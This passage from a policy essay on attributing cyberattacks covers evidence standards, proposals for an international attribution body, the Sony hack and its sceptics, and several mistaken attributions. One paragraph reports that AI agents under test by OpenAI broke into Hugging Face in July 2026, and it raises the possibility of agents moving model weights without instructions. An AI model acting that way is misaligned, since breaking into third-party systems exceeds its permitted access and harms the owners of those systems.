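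A treaty could create a duty to publish evidence, but governments disagree about whether they need new treaties. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026) describes this split in the UN working group of 2021–2025. Russia, China, Iran and others wanted new binding rules, while EU members, Japan, Australia and others thought existing law was enough. Brazil and the Philippines saw no contradiction between applying existing law and later negotiating new rules.

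### What China and Russia demand, and what they publish

Governments that the West often accuses have asked for much more evidence. In July 2021, after the United States and its allies blamed China for the Microsoft Exchange hack, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Zhao Lijian said the technical details the United States had released did not amount to "a complete chain of evidence". The same year, Russia told the UN that states should not publicly assign blame "without supplying necessary technical evidence".

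A complete chain of evidence, taken literally, would have to run from the victim's computers to the government that gave the order. Hardly any public attribution has met that standard. The White House's four-sentence statement on NotPetya fell far short of it, and China's own accusations against the United States do not meet it either.

Chinese accusations against the United States have become more official. In March 2020 the Chinese security company Qihoo 360 accused the CIA of hacking Chinese targets for 11 years. In September 2022 it joined a government body, the National Computer Virus Emergency Response Center, in accusing the NSA of breaking into Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, which does military research.

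The 2022 accusation came with more evidence than the British or American government published when it blamed Russia for NotPetya. The investigators said they had found 41 hacking tools, 16 of them identical to NSA tools that the Shadow Brokers had leaked. The intruders kept American working hours, stopped for American public holidays, and used American English. One of them made a typing or scripting mistake that revealed the name of a working directory.

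Much of this evidence is weak, though, since others could have used the leaked tools and faked the working hours and language. Dakota Cary, a researcher at the American security company SentinelOne, argued in 2024 that Chinese accusations generally relied on leaked American documents and lacked the technical data that would let others verify them. SentinelOne competes with Chinese companies, but readers can easily check his claim against what those companies published.

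China's later accusations were more specific but still left gaps in the published evidence. In April 2025 police in Harbin named three people they said worked for the NSA and accused them of attacking computer systems used for that year's Asian Winter Games. They also said that the University of California and Virginia Tech had been involved, but did not explain how. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of using 42 tools to hack the National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's official time. A technical report by the national cyber emergency centre compared one of the tools to DanderSpritz, an NSA toolkit that the Shadow Brokers had also leaked.

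The accusations may still be true. The NSA's job includes spying on China, and the leaks show that it had tools for doing so. But a match with leaked tools is not enough to link an intrusion to the agency that ordered it.

Russia did less to meet its own demand when it accused the NSA in June 2023 of hacking Apple phones. The FSB also said Apple had helped, which Apple denied, and published no evidence for either claim. The same day, Kaspersky released an analysis of malware found on its employees' iPhones but did not say who had made the malware.

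Beijing and Moscow's inconsistency suggests that they would have trouble following the strict rule they ask of others, though it does not make their demand for evidence wrong. It also suggests that a lower minimum standard would constrain them too.

### Showing evidence at lower cost

Governments have several ways to support an accusation without releasing their intelligence files. Technical indicators are the easiest to release, since agencies already publish them to help defenders. They are most persuasive when the agency explains why each one matters and how rare it is, which the Grizzly Steppe report did not do. Even good indicators usually identify only a group of intruders, not the state behind it.

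An indictment can go further by naming officers and describing what they did. But in *Bosnian Genocide* the International Court of Justice said that, as a general proposition, it could give no weight to the charges in an indictment, because they were only one party's allegations. US sanctions require even less testing. The Treasury needs a "reasonable basis" to put someone on its sanctions list, and American courts defer heavily to its judgement.

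The European Union's cyber sanctions, which date from 2019, are subject to stricter court review. The first list, in July 2020, named six people and three organisations over attacks including WannaCry and NotPetya. Each entry has a short statement of reasons, and anyone named can ask the EU's General Court to remove them from the list.

In *Kadi* (2013), a case about terrorism sanctions, the EU's highest court held that the authorities must show that at least one of their reasons for sanctioning a person is well founded, and that the person does not have to prove innocence. If the authorities withhold some of their evidence from the judges, the judges must decide the case using only the evidence they have seen. The same year, the EU's General Court annulled sanctions against Bank Mellat, an Iranian bank, partly because the EU had not supported its allegations.

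Officials preparing a sanctions list therefore have a reason to build a case they can defend in court, often from press and company reports. But judges review an entry only if somebody challenges it, and a serving intelligence officer has little reason to do so. The judges would also be reviewing a claim about a person or organisation, since the EU does not treat these sanctions as blaming a state.

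Instead of publishing its evidence, a government can share it with allies in secret. Wright argued that assessments become more certain as more states take part in attribution. But the Czech statement on Georgia shows that an ally may endorse a conclusion without having the forensic evidence. A joint statement would therefore be more informative if each government said whether it had examined that evidence.

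Cybersecurity companies can add confirmation that the public can inspect, without revealing a government's sources. Their customers' networks may also hold traces that no government has seen. But companies benefit from the publicity, and some depend on government contracts. They also use different names for the same intruders. FireEye calls one GRU group APT28, CrowdStrike calls it Fancy Bear and Kaspersky calls it Sofacy, so readers can easily mistake several reports on one group for evidence about several groups.

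A government could also present its evidence privately to the accused state. An essay in the collection by Levite and colleagues uses as a model a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on dangerous manoeuvres at sea. Their navies agreed to give notice of risky activities, raise complaints through military attachés and review them at annual meetings. Private talks gave each side a chance to correct an error or discipline a reckless captain without a public dispute.

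This would suit an intrusion by a unit that had exceeded its orders. It would work less well for a theft that Norland's government had ordered, since the victim would be giving its evidence to the people best able to work out where it came from.

### Proposals for an international body

Several groups have proposed leaving attribution to an independent body, whose findings might be more believable than a victim's accusation against its rival. The groups disagree mainly about whether governments should belong to it.

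- **Atlantic Council (2014).** This Washington think tank proposed a council of states that would reach a joint view on who was responsible. The accused state could present evidence in its defence, and the council could rule on damages.
- **Microsoft (2016).** The company wanted experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society to work together, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Members would include experts from all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and other experts could review the findings.
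- **RAND (2017).** Researchers at this American institute, with funding from Microsoft, proposed a "Global Cyber Attribution Consortium" of technical and policy experts from many countries, with no government representatives.

The RAND researchers excluded governments from the consortium because they might withhold evidence, distort the findings in their own interest or keep it from investigating their own operations. They thought there was enough expertise outside governments. That may be true of technical attribution, but linking a group to a government often requires intercepted communications or human sources. A consortium without governments would be more independent, but it would probably have to leave that link unresolved more often.

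Including governments might not solve the problem, because the United States would be reluctant to share an intercept of Russian military communications with a body that had Russian members. Microsoft's comparison with the IAEA is also imperfect. Treaties give the agency's inspectors a right to visit nuclear sites, but no treaty gives anyone the right to inspect a hacked company's records or a suspected attacker's servers.

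No independent international body has taken over attribution from governments and companies. The states with the most evidence tend to run cyber operations of their own, so supporting such a body would give it the power to expose them too. The permanent UN forum created in 2025 is for discussion and does not investigate incidents.

States have accepted something similar for chemical weapons. In 2018, over Russian objections, members of the OPCW empowered it to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. Its investigators reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin and chlorine on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. They had witnesses, soil samples and munition fragments, but Syria and Russia still rejected the finding.

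Eichensehr would welcome an international body as an addition to the present system but not as a replacement. It could investigate for victims that lack the money or skill to do so themselves, which would make a duty to publish evidence fairer to poorer states. But if it were the only investigator, its mistakes might go unchallenged, whereas several investigators can check one another. If governments published enough evidence for cross-checking, there would be less need for a central authority to decide which accusations are credible.

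## The Sony hack and the experts who doubted the FBI

When the US government blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it published some of its reasons, and security experts immediately began checking them. Several concluded that the FBI had accused the wrong country. They were right about many of the weaknesses in the published evidence, but evidence that emerged over the next four years pointed strongly to North Korea.

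### The attack

Sony Pictures, a Hollywood studio with a Japanese parent company, planned to release *The Interview* in late 2014. In this comedy, the CIA recruits a talk-show host and his producer to assassinate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un. *Sony's Nightmare Before Christmas* (DeSimone and Horton, 2017), a Johns Hopkins University case study, describes North Korea's reaction to the first trailer that June. The country's ambassador to the United Nations called distributing the film "the most undisguised terrorism and an act of war".

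On Friday 21 November, Sony executives received an email that demanded money for unspecified "great damage" the company had done. The following Monday, employees found a threatening message on their screens from a group calling itself the Guardians of Peace. The group's malware disabled thousands of computers by erasing the records they need to start up and find their files. Over the next few weeks, the group published files from across the company, including unreleased films, employees' medical records and embarrassing emails. It claimed to have taken 100 terabytes of data but released only about 200 gigabytes.

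On 8 December the Guardians of Peace publicly demanded that Sony stop showing "the movie of terrorism". On 16 December they threatened cinemas that planned to show *The Interview* and told people to remember 11 September 2001. The Department of Homeland Security quickly said the threat was unfounded, but the five largest cinema chains in North America dropped the film within a day. Sony released it online on 24 December.

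### The FBI's accusation

On 19 December the FBI announced that it had enough information to conclude that the North Korean government was responsible. President Obama said the same that day and promised a proportional response. The FBI's statement, the US Department of Justice's *Update in Sony Investigation*, gave three grounds:

- **Malware.** The program that deleted Sony's data had links to malware that the FBI knew North Koreans had developed. The similarities included specific lines of code, encryption algorithms and methods of deleting data.
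- **Network addresses.** The malware contained a list of internet addresses to contact. Several addresses associated with known North Korean infrastructure had communicated with addresses on that list.
- **An earlier attack.** The tools resembled those that North Korea had used against South Korean banks and media outlets in March 2013, an attack often called DarkSeoul.

The FBI said its conclusion was based only "in part" on these grounds, and that it had to withhold other evidence to protect sources and methods. It did not give a confidence level.

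All three grounds depended on earlier attributions to North Korea, which the FBI did not defend in its statement. The malware and the 2013 attack may also have been largely the same evidence, since the 2013 tools could have been among the "other malware" in the comparison.

Krebs (2014) reported that CrowdStrike had reached the same conclusion before the FBI announced it. CrowdStrike's Dmitri Alperovitch expressed high confidence, citing shared infrastructure, malware analysis and a record of the group's activity going back to 2006. CrowdStrike's assessment was a second opinion, but it relied largely on the same kinds of evidence as the FBI's.

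North Korea denied responsibility and proposed a joint investigation, which the United States rejected. In January 2015 the Obama administration imposed sanctions on North Korean government agencies and senior officials, as KTLA later reported.

On 7 January, facing continued doubts, FBI director James Comey made a new claim in a speech at Fordham University in New York. He said the Guardians of Peace had usually sent their emails and posted their messages through proxy servers, which hide a user's location, but several times they "got sloppy" and connected directly from IP addresses that only North Koreans used. According to Dark Reading's *FBI Director Says Sloppy North Korean Hackers Gave Themselves Away*, he added that they shut off the connection very quickly once they noticed.

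International Business Times' *Sony hackers 'got sloppy' and posted from North Korea servers* reported that Comey had urged the intelligence agencies to declassify this detail. He did not publish the addresses or the connection records. The Los Angeles Times' *FBI head details evidence that North Korea was behind Sony hack* (2015) quoted him dismissing the critics by saying, "They don't have the facts that I have". That was true, but without those facts the critics could not test his claims.

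### "Shared code proves little"

Marc Rogers, who ran security for the hacker conference DEF CON and worked for the internet company Cloudflare, was one of the most prominent sceptics. In The Daily Beast's *No, North Korea Didn't Hack Sony* (2014), he argued that two pieces of malware can derive from the same code even if different people operate them, because criminals lease malware to one another and source code leaks. He also doubted that North Korea was behind the earlier attacks.

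This was a sound objection to the evidence that was public at the time. The FBI had not said how rare the matching code was, so readers could not tell whether the match was strong evidence.

Rogers's argument was weaker where he guessed which malware the FBI had in mind. He thought it was probably DarkSeoul and Shamoon, which was used against oil companies in 2012 and whose code had leaked. The FBI's statement did not mention Shamoon, so the leak may have been irrelevant to the FBI's comparison.

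In *Did North Korea Really Attack Sony?* (2014), the American security researcher Bruce Schneier argued that such clues are easy to fake and even easier to misread. He warned that analysts can end up picking evidence that suits a story they already believe.

The malware had Korean language settings. The day before the FBI's statement, Rogers argued in a blog post, *The Sony hack is unlikely to be the work of North Korea* (2014), that these settings made North Korea a less likely culprit, because North Koreans speak their own dialect. He also pointed out that anyone can easily change the settings, which would make them poor evidence in either direction.

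### "Others could use the addresses"

Rogers looked up seven addresses that the malware contacted, in Thailand, Poland, Italy, Bolivia, Singapore, Cyprus and the United States. All but one were public proxies, and other malware operators had used them before. He understood the FBI to mean that North Korea had used these same addresses in earlier attacks.

The FBI had said that machines at North Korean addresses communicated with the addresses Rogers found to be public proxies. His finding weakened this evidence, because many people with no part in the attack might contact a public proxy. It did not refute the evidence, since the FBI might have known when the North Korean machines made contact and what they sent.

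Jeffrey Carr, a cybersecurity consultant, challenged the assumption that only the North Korean government could use a North Korean IP address. In *Sony, the DPRK, and the Thailand*, Carr (2014) explained that North Korea's internet provider was a joint venture with Loxley Pacific, a company based in Thailand. Someone who worked for Loxley Pacific, or broke into its network, might be able to enter North Korea's network and launch attacks that would appear to come from Pyongyang.

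After Comey's speech, *FBI Director Comey's Single Point Of Failure on Sony* (Carr, 2015) added that an HP scan had found outdated and possibly vulnerable equipment at North Korean addresses. South Korean officials had also relied on a briefly exposed North Korean address when they investigated the 2013 attack. If someone else had been using North Korea's addresses then, investigators in both cases would have made the same mistake.

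Carr was right that an address is not enough to identify an attacker, and Comey had offered no support for the crucial claim that only North Koreans used these addresses. But Carr showed only that an outsider could have used them. His evidence that one had was thin. Somebody had first released Sony's data from a Bangkok hotel about four kilometres from Loxley's offices, but many companies are that close to a large hotel in a capital city. Carr nevertheless wrote that hackers had tricked the United States into accusing North Korea of "a crime it didn't commit".

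### "The first demands did not mention the film"

The email of 21 November asked for money and did not mention *The Interview*. A week later, according to North Korea Tech's *Did North Korea hack Sony?*, the technology news site Re/code reported that Sony was investigating a link to North Korea. The hackers did not publicly name the film as a grievance until 8 December. Rogers thought they got the idea from the press and used it partly for fun and partly to mislead investigators. Schneier called the timing the most compelling evidence that the hackers had started out with no interest in North Korea.

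The sceptics described the public messages accurately, and it was reasonable to find the delay in mentioning the film odd. The delay fitted opportunistic hackers somewhat better than a North Korean operation, but it came nowhere near ruling North Korea out, because a government that intended to deny the attack would also have had a reason not to mention the film at first.

### "An insider fits better"

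Some of the malware contained details of Sony's internal network, including passwords. Rogers accepted that outsiders could have collected these over time but thought an insider was a simpler explanation. The attackers also seemed to want revenge, because they gave away data they could have sold. He thought a disgruntled employee or former employee was most likely responsible.

The security company Norse went further. Its senior vice president, Kurt Stammberger, told The Security Ledger (2014) that it had identified six people directly involved in the hack, including at least one former Sony employee who had worked in a technical role. Sony had laid her off that May. eWeek's *Security Community Debates Source of Sony Pictures Hack* reported that Norse also claimed to have found conversations between a disgruntled current or former employee and known hackers. Stammberger said in the Los Angeles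 Times' *Sony insider -- not North Korea -- likely involved in hack, experts say* (2014) that Norse could find no sign that North Korea had "ordered, masterminded or funded" the attack.

Norse took its findings to the FBI on 29 December. Engadget's *FBI maintains that North Korea hacked Sony as detractors mount* (2014) reports that the FBI did not change its conclusion, which it said drew on its own intelligence and that of other US agencies, foreign partners and private companies.

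The theory that an insider was responsible was the weakest of the main objections. The malware's author knew Sony's network, but an intruder with weeks of access could have learned about it. Sony had laid off many people, so finding one with a grievance and technical skills was not surprising. Schneier himself doubted the theory, because an insider would not have needed all the hacking tools that the attackers used.

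Gawker's *Sony Hack Was Likely an Inside Job by a Woman Named "Lena"* reported that Norse had agreed with the FBI not to show its data to anyone else, so outsiders could not check Norse's evidence either. Readers who doubted the FBI because its evidence was secret had the same reason to doubt Norse.

### American access to North Korea's networks

The day after Comey's speech, the director of the NSA told the same conference that his agency had helped the FBI by examining the malware and comparing the attack with patterns it had seen from "this actor over time". On 18 January 2015 the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had broken into North Korean networks before the attack on Sony. DeSimone and Horton note that many of the officials behind the story would not be named.

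If the report was right, it answered much of Carr's objection. An agency watching from inside the network could perhaps tell a North Korean operator from an intruder who was only passing through. Such access would also explain how Comey could say who used particular addresses.

In *Good Article on the Sony Attack*, Schneier (2015) wrote that he now believed North Korea was responsible, and he linked to the newspaper's article as the reason. The article gave outsiders no evidence they could test, but it changed their estimate of how much the government could know.

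### Operation Blockbuster

In February 2016 outsiders got much better evidence about the malware. Novetta (2016), an American data analysis company, announced the results of Operation Blockbuster, an investigation it had carried out with other companies, independently of Sony and the police.

Novetta's *Operation Blockbuster* explains the method. Analysts began with four malware samples that the security industry had identified as coming from the Sony attack. They wrote signatures to detect unusual pieces of code in those samples, then searched billions of files for matches. When a match contained new code, they wrote new signatures and searched again. They found about 2,000 matching samples and checked and catalogued about 1,000 of them by hand.

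The samples belonged to more than 45 malware families that had been in development since at least 2009. Some families shared encryption keys as well as code. Novetta concluded that a single group, or several closely linked ones, had carried out the Sony attack and many others, mainly against targets in South Korea and the United States. It named them the Lazarus Group.

This largely answered the objection about shared code. Rogers was right that one match might come from leaked or rented software, but dozens of related tools are much harder to explain that way, especially since Novetta had adjusted its signatures to exclude code in general circulation. Novetta found no clear link to Shamoon, whose makers had used the same commercial software component but different malware code.

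The findings were also strong evidence against the insider theory. Someone Sony had laid off in May 2014 would have needed access to tools that a group had been building for years. Novetta strongly believed that neither insiders nor activist hackers were responsible.

Novetta could not say whether the group worked for North Korea. It wrote only that its findings "could" support the FBI's attribution, and acknowledged that critics had asked important questions about public proxies. Most of its samples came from public collections, which contain only what people have chosen to upload. But it published signatures and file fingerprints so other laboratories could repeat the search.

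### The complaint against Park Jin Hyok

In September 2018 US prosecutors unsealed charges against Park Jin Hyok, the North Korean programmer whose employment Mikanagi and Mačák examined. The US Department of Justice announced the charges in *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*. The supporting affidavit in *Criminal Complaint*, by FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018), draws on about 100 search warrants covering roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to other countries.

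The affidavit answered the objection about the film most directly. From 2 September 2014, twelve weeks before the attack became visible, somebody using a Facebook account in the name of "Andoson David" researched Sony, *The Interview* and its actors. On two of the actors' Facebook pages, the account also posted links that promised nude photographs of celebrities but led to malware.

That malware was on a hacked web server. On 5 December somebody used the same server to email an executive at another entertainment company a link to data stolen from Sony. The people who targeted the film's actors in September therefore had access to the same server as the people distributing Sony's files in December. This is good evidence that the attackers were interested in *The Interview* long before the press suggested it to them.

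Whoever used the "Andoson David" account also researched *Opposite Number*, a planned British television series about a nuclear scientist taken prisoner in North Korea. The research began four days after North Korea denounced the series on 31 August. Somebody also broke into the network of Mammoth Screen, the company producing the series. A former Sony employee seeking revenge would have had no obvious reason to target a British drama.

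Shields also described how the attackers had probably got in without an insider's help. On 25 September a Sony employee received an email with a link to what looked like an advertising video. The file was malware, and the next day Sony's systems began contacting a Chinese address written into it. The attackers then had about two months to explore the network. One of their later programs contained the names of some 10,000 Sony computers, which Shields attributed to long and covert reconnaissance.

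That explains the detail that had impressed Rogers and Norse, though it does not strictly rule out help from an insider. The attack destroyed so many records that investigators could not fully reconstruct what the intruders had done.

According to Sony's records, a machine at a North Korean IP address scanned one of the company's web servers on 22 September and visited a Sony website at various times until 30 October. Shields wrote that the group had used four North Korean addresses from early 2014 to the end of 2015. In March 2016 its activity moved to four others, each higher than one of the original addresses by the same number. The group used one of the original four both for malicious activity and to log in to personal accounts, including some that Park used in his own name.

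Carr's theory could still be true only if an outsider had controlled the same North Korean connections for years, followed them when they moved, and shared them with North Korean programmers who used them to check their email. That is possible in principle but hard to believe.

No court has tested these claims. Shields sought to show only probable cause for an arrest, and Park was believed to be in North Korea when prosecutors announced the charges, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). In February 2021 prosecutors unsealed an indictment that added two men and alleged that all three belonged to units of North Korea's military intelligence agency. That allegation, if proved, would supply the direct link to the state that Mikanagi and Mačák could not find in the affidavit.

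The government has also never published an order to attack Sony, and its word "responsible" may not imply that there was one. An expert quoted in Dark Reading's *Sony Hacked By N. Korea, Hacktivists, Ex-Employee, Or All Of The Above?* thought the FBI might use the word whether a state had carried out an attack, ordered it or merely coordinated it.

### Doubting the evidence and naming another culprit

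When the FBI blamed North Korea for the Sony hack in December 2014, the published evidence did not show that North Korea was responsible. It did not follow that North Korea was not responsible, and it almost certainly was.

The sceptics had good reason to discount the three published grounds for blaming North Korea, but not to treat the weakness of those grounds as a sign of its innocence. A government with excellent intercepts, and a strong wish to protect them, might publish the same grounds as a government with no other evidence.

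Schneier mostly kept the two conclusions separate. He listed five possibilities, including an official North Korean operation, and noted that the words "in part" left room for secret evidence. He wrote that the NSA might have recordings of people discussing the plan. He also doubted that the government would make such a formal accusation without believing it. But officials can be sincere and wrong, and he recalled what the US government had said about Iraq's weapons before the 2003 invasion. Bellovin (2014), in *Did the DPRK Hack Sony?*, was similarly careful. He called the public evidence "rather flimsy" and said that the doubters might or might not be right.

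Rogers, Carr and Norse then offered their own explanations. Carr had written that whoever makes the charge bears the burden of proof, so by that rule Norse needed to prove its case against a former employee just as the FBI needed to prove its case against North Korea. The sceptics did not need evidence that it *wasn't* North Korea to show that the FBI's published case was incomplete, so Alperovitch was wrong to complain that they had produced none.

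Kevin Mandia, whose company investigated the attack for Sony, later said that Obama's support for the FBI had changed the public's question from whether North Korea did it to whether they believed the president. In *The Government Must Show Us the Evidence That North Korea Attacked Sony*, Schneier (2015) had asked the government to release its evidence so that the public would not have to rely on trust.

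The FBI could probably have offered more evidence with little risk to its secret sources. Shields wrote that on 8 December 2014, eleven days before the FBI's statement, he looked at the actors' public Facebook pages and found the "Andoson David" links from September. Once the FBI had tied those links to the attack, pointing to them would have undermined the claim that the hackers discovered *The Interview* through the press. But it might also have warned the suspects while investigators were still tracing their accounts. DeSimone and Horton note that the FBI may hold back evidence to build a prosecution, a reason for secrecy that applies even when no secret sources are at risk.

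## When the first accusation was wrong or overstated

Rogers, Carr and Norse doubted the FBI's account of the Sony hack and proposed other culprits, and they were almost certainly wrong. Officials and journalists have also been wrong about cyber operations, by naming the wrong culprit, reporting an attack that never happened, or overstating what real attackers achieved. In the Norland case, the victim's government might blame Norland for a criminal gang's theft, mistake an engineer's backup for a theft, or announce that Norland had stolen the model when its hackers had only tried to.

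Who made the claim also matters. A foreign ministry usually consults lawyers, intelligence agencies and allies before it formally accuses another state, while an anonymous official talking to a reporter may not have consulted anyone. Most of the errors below began as internal warnings, leaks or early remarks. The exception is a US Justice Department announcement from August 2026.

### The wrong culprit

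In early February 1998, analysts at a US Air Force monitoring centre in Texas noticed a regular pattern of break-ins to unclassified military networks. The United States was sending about 2,000 marines to the Persian Gulf at the time because Iraq had closed several sites to weapons inspectors. Investigators, who called the case Solar Sunrise, found that some of the traffic had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. Emirnet was one of the few internet gateways into Iraq, according to the National Security Archive (2023), an American research institute that publishes declassified documents.

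According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre warned President Clinton early on that a cyber war might be starting and that Iraq might be behind it. The intruders turned out to be two 16-year-old boys in Cloverdale, California, helped by Ehud Tenenbaum, a teenager in Israel.

Investigators took about three weeks to find them. The law required a court order to trace a connection back beyond the nearest internet provider, and investigators sought nine such orders. Meanwhile, they steered the intruders towards systems that had already been broken into and let them download files of almost no value. On 25 February federal agents searched both boys' homes, relying partly on a court-ordered wiretap. In *Items Proposed for Dissemination to the NSC*, a memo to the attorney general, FBI director Freeh (1998) reported that both had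 confessed and given information about the Israeli.

The clues that pointed to Iraq were real but weak. The trail also ran through Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, and officials worried about the Emirati provider because it fitted what they already feared. The timing proved little either. The intruders used a well-known flaw in the Solaris operating system that, Freeh noted, people had been exploiting for about a year. In December the Pentagon had told its administrators to fix it, but many had not, so any competent hacker could have got in that February.

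Nobody in the government publicly accused Iraq. The FBI classified the investigation as secret from its early stages. In a memo of 18 February, *Solar Sunrise Computer Intrusion* (1998), its National Security Division told field offices to refer press questions to headquarters without comment. After the FBI had searched the boys' homes, Hamre called the intrusions "the most organized and systematic attack the Pentagon has seen to date", but he gave no details and named no state, according to Route Fifty's *FBI suspects two teens in DOD systems attack* (1998).

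Hamre later told Kozaryn (1998), in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, that after about a week officials were convinced the intruders were probably ordinary hackers, but the foreign connections left them unsure. Investigators tested the premature suspicion of a foreign state before anyone announced it. It was still dangerous because it reached the president while American forces were preparing for possible strikes on the suspected country.

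In the JPMorgan case, officials shared their suspicions with reporters. In late August 2014 Bloomberg, citing two unnamed people familiar with the investigation, reported that Russian hackers had broken into JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, and that the FBI was considering whether this was retaliation for US sanctions over Ukraine. In October the *New York Times*, also citing unnamed sources, reported that the hackers appeared to have at least loose connections with Russian officials. By then the bank had disclosed that the hackers had taken contact details for 76 million households and 7 million small businesses.

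Later that month an FBI official said there was no indication that the breach was retaliation for sanctions. In November 2015 prosecutors in New York charged two Israelis and an American with running a criminal business that had used the hack to find targets for a stock fraud. The gang bought cheap shares, promoted them to people whose details it had stolen, and sold once the price rose.

The leaks were partly right, because the man who broke into the bank was Russian. Andrei Tyurin worked from Moscow for one of the Israelis, pleaded guilty in New York in 2019 and received a 12-year sentence in 2021. An analyst who had traced the intrusion to Russia in August 2014 would have been correct. The mistake was to infer that the Russian government was involved because the hacker was in Russia. The published reports contained little evidence of government involvement beyond the timing and skill of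 the intrusion.

In April 2015, attackers calling themselves the "Cyber Caliphate" took the French broadcaster TV5Monde's channels off the air. They made the first false claim about who was responsible by posing as Islamic State supporters. French ministers treated the attack as probable terrorism, and anti-terrorism prosecutors in Paris opened an investigation.

By June, according to press reports, investigators were looking at Russian hackers instead. FireEye had found that the Cyber Caliphate's website shared internet infrastructure with APT28, the GRU group. France's foreign ministry did not formally blame the GRU until April 2025, ten years after the attack.

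Ministers were slow to accuse a state in the TV5Monde case, so the early error did not damage relations with an innocent country. But the later finding is less certain than the one in the JPMorgan case, because Tyurin confessed and nobody from the GRU has admitted attacking TV5Monde. The corrected attribution also rests partly on evidence that France has not published.

Officials can also correct a public error quickly. In March 2013, the day after malware wiped computers at South Korean banks and broadcasters, the country's communications regulator said a Chinese IP address was involved. It withdrew the claim a day later. Nonghyup, one of the banks, had been using the same address inside its own network, and investigators had mistaken it for one in China. The regulator had not accused the Chinese government, but many people probably inferred that it was responsible.

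The culprit in a cyber operation may be an AI agent rather than a state, a gang or a person. In July 2026 AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The FBI declined to comment on the incident (Combs 2026, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*). Investigators who find that model weights have left a company's network now have to consider whether an AI agent moved them without anyone's instructions. That possibility hardly arose when Rid and Buchanan wrote about competing hypotheses in 2014.

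### An attack that never happened

On 8 November 2011 a water pump burned out at a small utility near Springfield, Illinois. Two days later the state's terrorism and intelligence centre circulated a report that hackers had caused the failure. They had supposedly stolen passwords from a software supplier, entered the utility's control system from a Russian IP address and switched the pump on and off until it broke.

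The centre had not intended to publish its report. Joe Weiss, a consultant on the security of industrial control systems, obtained a copy and described it to journalists because he thought other utilities needed a warning. Newspapers then reported what looked like the first foreign cyberattack to damage an American utility.

On 22 November the Department of Homeland Security and the FBI said they had found no evidence of an intrusion. *Wired* explained the Russian address a week later. Jim Mimlitz, a contractor who had helped set up the control system, had been on a family holiday in Russia that June. The utility had phoned to ask him to look at some data, so he logged in from there. His username was in the log next to the Russian address, but the centre's analysts assumed that somebody had stolen his password, and they did not call him.

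A preliminary report by a government body had mistaken two ordinary events five months apart for a foreign attack, and it became news when it leaked. Checking each fact separately would not have exposed the error, because the login was genuine, the address was Russian and the pump was broken. Nobody had established that the login had anything to do with the pump. The *Washington Post*'s 2016 story about the laptop at Burlington Electric made a similar mistake, reporting a real connection to a listed address as an attack on the electricity grid.

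A company that trains AI models could make this mistake too. It routinely moves very large files between data centres, and some of its staff log in while travelling. Before asking which state took the model's weights, investigators would have to rule out an ordinary transfer that an employee forgot to record.

### Targets described as victims

On 26 August 2026 the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had seized internet domains that a Chinese state-sponsored group called QTFY used for hacking. The group's members worked for a company in Nanjing and ran two platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched for vulnerable devices such as home routers and infected them. QTRouter passed the hackers' traffic through those devices, so an attack could seem to come from another country or from a machine near the victim.

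The announcement named NASA, the Federal Reserve, the departments of Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services, the National Institutes of Health and the Senate among the "victims of QTFY computer intrusion activity". Two days later the department changed the wording to "among the targets of QTFY". According to a note at the foot of the new version, quoted by Vicens and Satter (2026) in *US officials revise claims that government agencies were hacked by Chinese*, the edits were made to match the FBI affidavit supporting the seizures. The department told Vicens and Satter that the original had "described all agencies as victims", although the affidavit made clear that the hackers had compromised only some of them.

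The affidavit, as Vicens and Satter describe it, alleges intrusions in September 2024 at three of the Energy Department's national laboratories, the National Institutes of Health, another health agency and a company that makes security devices. Those intrusions account for only three of the seven bodies on the list. The attempt on NASA failed because the agency had already fixed the software flaw. The affidavit names the Federal Reserve and the Justice Department as targets of QTFY, but does not describe the group breaking into either.

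The Senate's place on the list was even odder. The Justice Department called it a victim, but on the day of the announcement the FBI, which is part of the department, issued a technical advisory about the same group with the NSA and a US Cyber Command unit. The advisory described an attempt on the Senate's networks in March 2026 as unsuccessful.

The more technical documents were worded more carefully. The advisory's title, as given in the NSA's notice (2026), says that QTFY "targets" military and critical infrastructure. Reporters who used the affidavit were also more accurate than those who relied on the announcement. The Record's *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools*, published the same day, listed the Federal Reserve, the Senate and NASA among the "targeted agencies". TechRadar made the stronger claim in a headline dated 28 August, the day of the correction: *US says Chinese hackers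 broke into Justice Department, NASA, Federal Reserve, Senate*.

*The Justice Department rewrote its own hacking announcement two days later* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that hackers working for states target federal agencies almost routinely, while a breach affects everyone whose data the agency held. The distinction between being targeted and being breached also mattered for SolarWinds, where far more customers were exposed than compromised.

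China had responded before the correction. On 27 August Lin Jian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, transcript of *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on August 27, 2026*, 2026). He added that the United States had never answered China's accusation about the National Time Service Center. The Chinese embassy said Washington was using cybersecurity to "smear or discredit China". Neither response mentioned the list of victims, the part that was wrong.

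The correction did not affect the claim that QTFY was state-sponsored. An FBI official said the Nanjing company sold stolen data and hacking services to China's military and intelligence agencies, but The Record reports that QTFY also had unspecified customers outside the government. So even someone who accepts the whole affidavit would need further evidence to say that the Chinese state ordered a particular break-in.

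### Why nobody knows the error rate

Nobody can calculate how often governments blame the wrong state. Rupp and Paulus counted 164 attributions for four countries over nine years, but nobody knows how many were false.

Denials by the accused don't help show whether an accusation was wrong, because states tend to deny everything. Lin rejected the whole QTFY announcement, including the intrusions that the Justice Department still alleges. If a government would issue the same denial whether it was guilty or innocent, the denial doesn't change the odds that it is guilty.

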